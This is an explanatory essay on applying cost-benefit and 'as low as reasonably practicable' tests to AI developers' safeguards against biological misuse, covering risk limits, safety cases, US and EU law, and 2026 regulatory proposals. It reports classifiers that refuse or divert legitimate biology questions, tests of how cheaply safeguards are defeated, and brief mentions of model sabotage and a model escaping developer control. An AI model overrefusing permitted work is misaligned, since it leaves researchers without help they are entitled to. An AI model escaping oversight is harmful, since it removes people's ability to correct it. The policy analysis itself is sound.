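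The choice of rate matters again if the disaster could end humanity, because most of the people who would die or never be born belong to later generations. Rheinberger and Treich describe how the judge Richard Posner tried to put a price on human extinction in 2100. He multiplied a population of 12 billion by $28 million each, a figure he set high to reflect the horror of extinction, and got $336 quadrillion. At that price, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth $336 million. Others consider the figure much too small.

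Posner's figure includes the lives of people alive in 2100 but not later generations. The usual method for valuing lives can't account for those generations, because it starts from what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. People who haven't been born can't pay, and no insurance against the end of the economy could pay out. Analysts who include later generations have to decide on ethical grounds how much those lives count.

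Extinction is also irreversible, which can make it worth paying to wait. Suppose a new technology would bring £8 billion in benefits, but has a 1 in 100 chance of causing £500 billion in damage. Going ahead now is worth £3 billion on average. If a year's delay costs £1 billion and reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is worth £6.9 billion on average. If the year reveals nothing, the delay wastes £1 billion.

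Precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck notes that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours acting early, but that money spent on insulating homes or redesigning cars cannot be recovered if the danger turns out to be small, which favours waiting. A temporary restriction is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one with the same yearly cost, provided someone uses the time to learn more about the danger.

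### Precaution and its victims

If the probabilities are this unreliable, regulators might do better with a rule that doesn't need them. HSE tells its major-hazard inspectors to apply the precautionary principle when two conditions hold. There must be evidence that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, or at least a plausible causal explanation of how it might. The science must also be too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a safety measure with confidence.

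Under this rule, an operator might have to adopt a £5 billion measure against the attack that kills 10 million people, because the measure could be worth £200 billion. The first condition partly protects against Pascal's mugging, since an invented danger has no evidence behind it. But the rule doesn't specify how plausible the explanation must be, and clever people can find a plausible route to disaster for most new technologies.

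Precaution is easiest to defend when there is a good substitute. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that easily escapes into the air, and HSE supports keeping the ban because industry can use other substances. Nobody needed to estimate the number of cancers precisely, because industry lost little by giving up the chemical.

Precaution also harms people when there is no substitute. If a chemical company replaces a large storage tank with drums, its neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums are in more danger. HSE requires the company to count the added risk to the workers. However, the company only has to count such risks as far as it controls them, so its analysis may leave out deaths elsewhere.

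Suppose the measure against the attack also delays new medicines and so causes 2,000 deaths a year. On the middle estimate it saves only 1,000 lives a year, so it does more harm than good. If that estimate is 100 times too low, the measure saves 100,000 lives a year, far more than the delay loses. Decision-makers following a rule to avoid the worst case would adopt the measure under either estimate. But the rule could not settle the choice if the delayed medicines included a vaccine that might stop a natural pandemic, because both options could then end in catastrophe. Weitzman raised the same difficulty about climate change, since nuclear power and geoengineering carry extreme risks of their own.

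Sunstein has argued both sides. In Rheinberger and Treich's account, he wants cost-benefit analysis to give extra weight to catastrophic losses, and worries that people neglect unlikely disasters such as the worst effects of global warming. He has also argued that rich countries spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters, because the public overestimates the dangers it dreads and politicians respond to its fears. The two positions are compatible if people neglect some disasters and overreact to others, but then public concern is a poor guide to which disasters are being neglected.

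### Ceilings and robust choices

A fixed ceiling on risk, such as HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths, prevents an operator from justifying a higher risk by pointing to large profits or benefits. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. The limit drawn at Canvey Island is an example, since different ministers might have drawn it elsewhere. A ceiling also takes no account of benefits, so it would treat a vaccine factory and a fireworks factory alike.

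A ceiling on risk also requires a probability estimate. If the limit is one in a million and the estimate of one in 10 million may be wrong by a factor of 100, nobody can tell whether the operator has met the limit. Combining a ceiling with cost-benefit analysis, as British regulators do, doesn't solve this, because both depend on the same uncertain estimate.

Analysts who use robust decision methods assume that nobody can agree on that number. They compare the options under several estimates and look for an option that does tolerably well under all of them. The next table adds a cheaper measure, which costs £500 million a year and prevents 60% of the harm that the £5 billion measure would. Each figure is the cost of the measure plus the harm it fails to prevent, in billions of pounds a year.

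| Option | Low estimate of harm | Middle estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.02 | 2 | 200 |
| Spend £500 million | 0.51 | 1.3 | 80.5 |
| Spend £5 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much worse the chosen option turns out than the one that would have been best in hindsight. Doing nothing could turn out £195 billion worse, the cheaper measure £75.5 billion worse, and the £5 billion measure only about £5 billion worse, so the rule selects the £5 billion measure.

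The analyst doesn't have to say how likely the high estimate is, but does have to decide whether to include it. If the highest plausible harm were £20 billion instead of £200 billion, the largest regret from the cheaper measure would be £3.5 billion, and the rule would select that measure. People would then argue about which cases belong in the table instead of about probabilities. That may be progress, because they can see which case determines the decision and question it directly.

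Analysts can also work backwards from the cost. At £2 million a life, a measure that costs £5 billion a year is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of the attack by at least 1 in 4,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, it is compulsory if it cuts that chance by at least 1 in 40,000. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 falls between the two, so if it is right, whether the measure is compulsory depends on the choice of factor. A measure that costs £10 million a year needs to cut the chance by only 1 in 2 million. Even the lowest estimate in the example is twice that, so the operator should adopt the measure without waiting for a better estimate.

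## What would the reasonably practicable test require of an AI developer?

Suppose a regulator applied the ALARP test to the developer in the earlier safeguards example. Without safeguards, its model would add 46 expected deaths a year by helping novices with a biological attack. Safeguards, mainly blocking classifiers, would cut that to eight. Preventing those 38 deaths a year would be worth £76 million at £2 million per life.

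The regulator would first ask whether the risk was intolerable, because no cost-benefit analysis can justify a risk that high. AI has no agreed limit, but HSE's limit for a major industrial site is a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Even with safeguards, the model adds 0.008 successful attacks a year, or 1 in 125, which is 40 times that limit. Under HSE's figure, the developer would have to find much stronger safeguards or withhold the model, whatever the cost. A regulator might set a looser limit for a product with a billion users than for one factory. The rest of this example assumes a limit loose enough to permit even the unguarded model, so that costs matter.

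### Good practice among a few companies

The developer would next follow relevant good practice, but HSE acknowledges that some hazards may have none. In such cases, under HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design*, inspectors expect a new facility to be no riskier than the best existing ones that do a comparable job. If some companies achieve a higher standard, inspectors may ask the others whether it has become good practice.

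Classifiers that block help with biological weapons are the safeguard most likely to count as good practice. Anthropic says some other companies have adopted classifiers similar to its own. If the regulator recognised them as such, a developer couldn't refuse to use them, or an equally good alternative, on grounds of cost.

That still wouldn't settle how strong the classifiers must be. In FAR.AI's tests, the estimated cost of defeating safeguards ranged from $58 to more than $14,000 across leading models. An inspector who followed HSE's guidance would compare a new model with the best protected of those tested. Anthropic promises less in its scaling policy. It commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, from 2025, whereas HSE expects standards to rise over time.

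### The options and their costs

For anything that good practice doesn't cover, the developer would work through its options, starting with the safest, and adopt the first that was reasonably practicable. For a model that can help with a biological attack, the list of options might look like this.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not releasing the model | Only thieves and insiders could misuse it | All the sales, and all the benefits to users |
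| Staged access | Vetted users get the full model first | Other customers wait, or get a restricted version |
| Filtering training data | The model doesn't learn some dangerous material | Weaker performance in related science |
| Blocking classifiers | Separate programs stop dangerous answers | Computing, and wrongly refused requests |
| Identity checks | Banned users find it harder to return | Staff time, and delays for legitimate users |

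Developers have published few figures for most of these. In February 2026, Anthropic said only that removing some training data had "somewhat hampered" Claude Opus 4.6's capabilities. It added that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the model might be able to undo the removal with further training.

Classifiers are the best-documented safeguard. The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version needed much less, but Anthropic reports that it still increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million harmless requests.

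*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of real traffic. The successor needed one-fortieth of the computing of a baseline classifier that the researchers built for comparison. That baseline was not the 2025 system, so the new classifiers don't necessarily add only one-fortieth of the 23.7% that the 2025 system added.

Falling costs can change what the test requires. If the developer spends £1 billion a year on running its model, classifiers that add 23.7% cost £237 million. That is slightly more than three times the £76 million benefit, so the developer must use them under a disproportion factor of 10 but could refuse them under a factor of 3. If better classifiers add only 2%, they cost £20 million, and the developer must use them even without any bias towards safety.

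An average refusal rate can also hide a heavy burden on a small group. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. But the classifier still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

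Those users still get help, but with some loss of performance. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scored about as well as the older Opus 4.8 in areas where its classifiers intervened. Elsewhere it scored about as well as Mythos 5, a version of the same model that Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in cybersecurity, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

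Identity checks can reduce this burden. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to several models with more permissive safeguards. The developer should assess classifiers and identity checks together, because strict classifiers may be reasonably practicable only if approved researchers can get past them. It must also count the added risk that an attacker obtains or exploits an approved account.

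Delay is another option. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have held Fable 5 back by weeks or months. An oil company can sell its oil later, but an AI developer could count lost sales as a cost because its model may soon be out of date and it may never recover them. If the developer's model earns £50 million a month until a successor replaces it on a fixed date, a two-month delay costs £100 million. Compared with releasing the model unguarded, the delay prevents about eight expected deaths, a benefit valued at £15 million. The cost is between six and seven times the benefit, so the developer would have to wait if the disproportion factor were 10, but not if it were 3.

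Anthropic avoided both the delay and much of the risk by launching Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, but this left biologists with most of the burden.

### Whose losses count?

Under HSE's rules, the biologists' losses don't count, because a duty-holder may count only its own costs. The developer could count its computing costs and the sales it loses because customers dislike the restrictions, but not a scientist's wasted month or a patient's longer wait for a drug.

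Anthropic considers a wider range of downsides, including harm to life sciences research. In its February report, it doubted whether any way of making the risk from new weapons very low would "pass a cost-benefit test from a societal point of view". It gave no figures and said it would keep assessing the question. The much stricter classifiers on Fable 5 suggest that Anthropic later judged the downsides worth accepting, at least for a more dangerous model.

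Suppose that extending the classifiers to cover new weapons would prevent ten expected deaths a year, a benefit valued at £20 million. The extension would cost the developer £50 million a year, and the resulting delays to research would cost everyone else £1 billion.

| Costs included | Total cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Result under a factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's only | £50 million | 2.5 | The developer must extend the classifiers |
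| Everyone's | £1.05 billion | 52.5 | The developer may refuse |

The wider tally can also be stricter. Suppose the developer would lose £2 billion in sales by withholding its model, but its customers could switch to a rival's model that is nearly as useful and doesn't help attackers. Most of the £2 billion would move to the rival, and society might lose only £100 million. Withholding the model would prevent 46 deaths, worth £92 million. The cost of withholding is about 22 times the benefit on HSE's tally, but almost equal to it on the wider tally. If the cost must exceed 10 times the benefit to justify release, the developer may release the model on HSE's tally but not on the wider one.

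HSE's rule makes sense for a factory whose customers can buy the same chemical elsewhere. It fits a frontier model less well, because a biologist may have no equally good substitute, and a test that left out that loss could require safeguards that do more harm than good. But counting users' losses also gives the developer more room to argue against restrictions it already wants to avoid. Anthropic loses sales when it restricts biology, and outsiders can't easily check a claim about medicines that nobody has discovered yet. A developer that relies on users' losses in its argument should estimate them as openly as it estimates the risk.

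The Fingleton review's proposal would move the British test towards Anthropic's, because decision-makers would consider whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity.

### One safeguard or the whole company?

Anthropic also applies a broader test than ALARP. Its scaling policy requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In February, Anthropic concluded that its AI development and deployment as a whole passed a societal cost-benefit test. It argued that staying at the frontier lets it promote especially beneficial uses of AI, make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and advise governments from experience. It conceded that it might also be speeding up less careful developers, an effect it called difficult to analyse.

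A company's benefits can exceed its expected harm even if it leaves out a cheap precaution. Suppose its work brings £10 billion a year in benefits and £1 billion in expected harm, and a £10 million safeguard would halve the harm. The benefits exceed the harm with or without the safeguard, but ALARP requires it because it would prevent £500 million of expected harm, 50 times its cost.

ALARP can permit an activity that does more harm than good. If a company does £10 billion of expected harm and £1 billion of good, and no affordable safeguard would help, its risk may already be as low as reasonably practicable. Only an upper limit on tolerable risk would rule the activity out, and AI has no agreed limit. A regulator would therefore need to judge the whole activity as well as each safeguard.

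Anthropic sometimes weighs individual measures, as it did with the classifiers for new weapons. But outsiders can't tell from its verdict on the whole company which safeguards it rejected or how close the decision was. According to Mowshowitz, the August report again found that the company passed. He sees merit in some of the claimed benefits, but says that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about this.

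### Would a rival's model do the same harm?

A developer may argue from marginal risk that a safeguard is pointless because attackers would use another company's model. Anthropic's earlier policy ruled out this argument by committing the company to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did.

Anthropic dropped that commitment because it feared that the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The marginal risk argument is partly right, because one company can't prevent an attack that several models make equally easy, but every company could make the same argument.

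Suppose three companies offer equally capable models without safeguards. If only one adds safeguards, attackers move to the other two and no lives are saved, so on a marginal analysis that company may refuse to spend anything. The other two can reason the same way, and the 46 expected deaths a year continue. If all three added safeguards, they would prevent 38 of those deaths, and under a factor of 10 the companies might have to spend up to £760 million a year between them.

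HSE's guidance on design avoids a low baseline by comparing a new facility with the best existing practice. A developer that relies on marginal risk compares its model with whatever attackers could use instead, which may be the worst-protected model on the market. If enough companies release models on that basis, weak protection could also come to look like normal industry practice.

The marginal risk argument also assumes that rivals won't change their safeguards. Biological classifiers have spread to other companies, which suggests that rivals sometimes do, and a regulator could require all of them to act at once. Marginal risk is therefore a better argument for common rules than for releasing a model without safeguards.

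Anthropic has set conditions on its use of the argument. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These conditions make the reasoning more visible but don't reduce the risk. Anthropic's February report didn't depend on the argument, because it rated the risk low or very low even if every developer had similar models and practices.

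### Starting before the model exists

So far the example starts with a finished model, which safety engineers think is too late. HSE says the design stage offers the greatest potential for reducing risk, and for AI much of that stage comes before training.

Suppose that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data would prevent 20 expected deaths over a model's life, a benefit worth £40 million. Before training, the filtering costs £5 million, so the developer must do it. After training, the developer would have to retrain the model on the filtered data, which costs £500 million. That is 12.5 times the benefit, so the developer may refuse if the test excuses measures that cost more than 10 times their benefit. A developer can therefore pass the test with a more dangerous model if it first applies the test at release rather than before training.

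Feakins and colleagues make the same criticism of AI safety cases in general. They add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in other industries. That record gives the researchers little support if they leave out the methods those industries use.

AI researchers don't seem to have replied directly, though they had partly anticipated the criticism. The 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues focuses on release decisions but says its framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a later paper by Hilton and colleagues discusses development and suggests a separate safety case for the first stage of training, but they object to the separation because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

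The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a different criticism of safety cases, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start of development.

AI researchers can't predict everything a general-purpose model will be able to do before they train it, whereas an aircraft designer knows what the aircraft is for. This uncertainty is a good reason to test the finished model thoroughly, but it does less to excuse ignoring hazards that are easy to foresee, such as a model learning virology from virology papers.

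Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that frontier safety cases assess a model's capabilities apart from the setting where people will use it. They consider the work on catastrophic misuse essential, but want it to be part of a case for the whole system, including the people, software and organisation around the model. A model that only vetted staff at a drug company can use may need different safeguards from the same model on a free public website. They also want risk reduction to be proportionate, so that it doesn't unjustifiably compromise other values such as fairness and autonomy. That is closer to Anthropic's wide tally than to HSE's narrow one.

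HSE doesn't explicitly require duty-holders to record every option they considered, but it doubts they could show that a risk was ALARP without discussing the ones they rejected. For an AI developer, those would include filtering more of the training data and not training certain abilities.

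## Who should judge whether the risk is acceptable?

Someone has to decide how much risk from an AI model is acceptable, and someone has to check that the model meets that standard. The Office for Nuclear Regulation does both for British nuclear plants, by publishing target figures and judging each operator's safety case. AI developers have mostly set their own standards and checked their own models against them.

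### Setting the level

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes numerical limits on risk, ideally set by regulators. A risk threshold combines a likelihood with a severity, for example a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The danger levels in companies' frameworks are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not how likely harm is. A company could compare each model's estimated risk with the limit directly, or work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed the limit and set its capability threshold there.

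A numerical risk limit fixes the objective before the test results are known, and it puts different dangers on one scale. A company that set its danger levels for biology and cyberattacks separately might tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. A regulator that sets only the limit can also leave companies to find the cheapest way of meeting it.

The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Righetti's estimates for bioterrorism with an unguarded model ranged so widely that a limit of 10,000 deaths a year would fall inside the range, so they couldn't show whether the risk exceeded it. A limit also rewards companies for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a biological attack to a different assessor, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.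 But small biases would still multiply. If five assessors each gave half the true figure for their step, the combined estimate would be 1/32 of the true figure.

They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Better risk estimates would also require governments to share their intelligence about malicious groups and companies to share what they know about their models' capabilities.

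Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to be much help in choosing one for AI. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations are 100,000 times stricter. The illustrative AI limit from Buhl and colleagues, 1 in 10 million, would be well within the acceptable range in Britain but 100 times too high in Switzerland.

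Shipping regulators have tried to derive a limit on risk from benefits. They took the ratio of deaths to benefits in aviation, which has a good safety record, and applied it to ships, measuring benefits by company revenue. This would work badly for AI because the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's revenue.

A risk limit should also specify which risks and which companies it covers. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI limit that applied to each company separately would let the total risk grow with the number of companies. If five companies each ran a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, the public would face a total risk of 1 in 2 million a year.

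Later work mostly agrees that the decision belongs to the public. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns it to regulators acting through democratically legitimate processes, and asks developers to state their own limits until regulators decide. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends wide consultation and a safety margin for errors in the estimates.

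Developers have been slow to state how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 4% for setting its risk tolerance, because the company promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining "acceptable". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that developers also measure marginal risk against different baselines.

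### Consent

Koessler and colleagues mention that accepting a risk might also require the consent of the people exposed to it. Someone who dies in a deliberate epidemic may never have used the model that helped cause it and had no way to opt out, while the company that released the model keeps the revenue. This is the strongest reason for taking the decision away from developers, and it would apply even if their risk estimates were perfect.

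No company could get consent from everyone on Earth, and if each person had a veto, a single objection could block any release. The practical substitute is to have a public body decide, as long as the people at risk can influence it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, consulted the public on its safety goals. Publishing a numerical estimate of the risk makes this kind of consent more meaningful, because people can't judge whether to accept a risk described only as "very low".

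A national regulator can't represent everyone at risk. An epidemic could spread anywhere, so the risk an American regulator accepts would also fall on people in Nigeria, who have no vote on it. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common limit, but the differences between British and Swiss practice suggest this would be hard.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

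| | Must the developer argue that the risk is acceptable? | Can anyone refuse the argument? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in a report to the EU's AI Office on each model | Not before release, but the EU can later restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53 | No, it must publish and follow a policy and summarise its risk assessments | No |
| RAISE Act | No, its duties are similar to California's | No |

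The Code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A company that signs it must set its own definition of acceptable risk in advance, release a model only if the risk meets that definition, and explain its conclusion to the AI Office. The AI Office doesn't license models, but since August 2026 the EU has had powers to demand information, test models and fine companies. Companies that don't sign must show that they meet their duties under the Act in some other way.

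SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, but not to show that the remaining risk is low enough. California can fine a company for breaking its own policy or making false statements about it, so a company with a weak policy would comply if it followed that policy and described it truthfully.

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. The final version dropped the ban. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

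None of these laws works like the British system for nuclear plants and oil platforms, where the operator can't start until the authorities accept its safety case. All three also let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What outside reviewers have found

Independent reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's safety argument, as the evaluation non-profit METR (2026) did in a case that did not concern misuse. METR examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

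Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also examined a revised version of the report and still found the support inadequate in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

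A regulator in METR's position would have had good reason to return the argument for revision, even if it agreed with the conclusion. METR could only publish its objections, which it did in May, about three months after the company's report.

METR's other recent reviews also concern models acting on their own. It reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The nearest equivalent for misuse is MCNAIR's review of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help develop new weapons.

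Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it hadn't. Anthropic did publish a review by Claude. The Next Web reports that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for this purpose. A model may well spot errors that staff have missed, but a review by the company's own product isn't independent.

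In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five AI companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025. They charged the companies with "unwarranted confidence" in their safety techniques and their understanding of the risks. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or how the company would estimate it. The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, though the paper gives their own views.

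Critics have added words they consider missing to AI companies' sentences. Where Google DeepMind wrote about models "reaching" a dangerous level, they added "assessed as", because a test can miss an ability that the model has. They want each company to estimate its total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits.

Part of the criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic has published rough odds for new biological weapons. But contractors' use of its models without classifiers is a good example of a danger a company left off its list. Collman and colleagues admit that a figure for unknown dangers may be a guess. Such a guess couldn't show that a model met a limit of 1 in 10 million, although it might show that the company had no basis for claiming it did.

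### Three proposals from late 2026

American companies have proposed that the government do more of the checking. They differ over who could stop a release.

| | Grounds for stopping a model | Who checks | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Outside evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal court |
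| Dario Amodei's plan, November | "An unacceptable risk to the public" | Government agencies or testers they license | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Microsoft's framework, December | Standards that governments would set | The company, outside assessors and the government | The government, with powers that increase with the risk |

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Their pay could not depend on their findings.

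*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why safety advocates objected to the bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court that owed no deference to its opinion or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill doesn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The ALARP test, by contrast, is weighted toward reducing risk.

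The word "imminent" could also exclude much of the risk from misuse. In the earlier invented example, the model without safeguards added 0.046 successful attacks a year, or about one every 22 years, and each attack killed 1,000 people. A court might reasonably find that no attack was imminent, even though the model added 46 expected deaths a year.

The October draft was weaker than Anthropic's own advice in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. The *Framework* warned that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggested that the government rate evaluators, explore licensing them, and assign the best ones to companies at random. It also said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal system. The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators.

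Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a stronger plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that it would make testing mandatory and let the government block internal training and use as well as releases. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators might have had a better chance of finding the unfiltered contractor platforms than someone who saw only the finished report. The last two of his five principles, a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next and a limit on the industry's pace, matter less for misuse.

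Amodei conceded in a 7 December post that the October draft would have overridden too many state laws (Chinese translation published by the news site 凤凰网, 2026). He now wants federal rules mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

The next day Microsoft published *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would have legal authority to require more tests or safeguards and, in serious cases, to restrict a developer's access to computing power. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would be able to halt releases by mid-2027. Microsoft also wants companies that sell computing power or access to high-risk capabilities to check who their customers are, which could help identify a malicious user whom the model's developer never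 sees.

### Objections to government review

Without an outside authority, companies judge for themselves whether their risk is acceptable, and both Amodei and Microsoft now say that this isn't good enough. Amodei argues that even if most companies are careful, a single careless one can endanger the public. This is especially true of misuse, because attackers can switch to the careless company's model.

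But regulators may not know enough to judge the risk well themselves. Amodei has acknowledged that they often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that rules written before anyone understands a technology may impose costs without reducing the danger. A safety case eases this problem by making the developer explain its reasoning. A reviewer doesn't need to know how to build a model to notice that someone has counted a missing answer as a "no". Judging whether a virology test is a good stand-in for a real attack is much harder, and few people can.

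A regulator also needs enough staff to review models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal under which a US government body would test each model before release, but the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. With too few testers, models could be released before their tests were finished. Suppose five companies each release a model every two months and one team needs six weeks to review each model. The agency would need four teams to complete the 30 reviews a year, which a government could afford. The institute thinks that because there are only about five leading companies, government reviews could be faster than building a private industry of assessors.

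Licensing may also favour established companies. If a safety case costs £20 million, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with £10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with £200 million. Large companies are also helping to write the rules. The consultant Neely (2026) observes in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that regulated companies tend to propose a standard they can already meet.

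Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them. Under Anthropic's June framework, the duties would apply only to a developer that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either had over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. But Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests adding a threshold based on capability. Until one is added, a small company could release a dangerous model without making a safety case.
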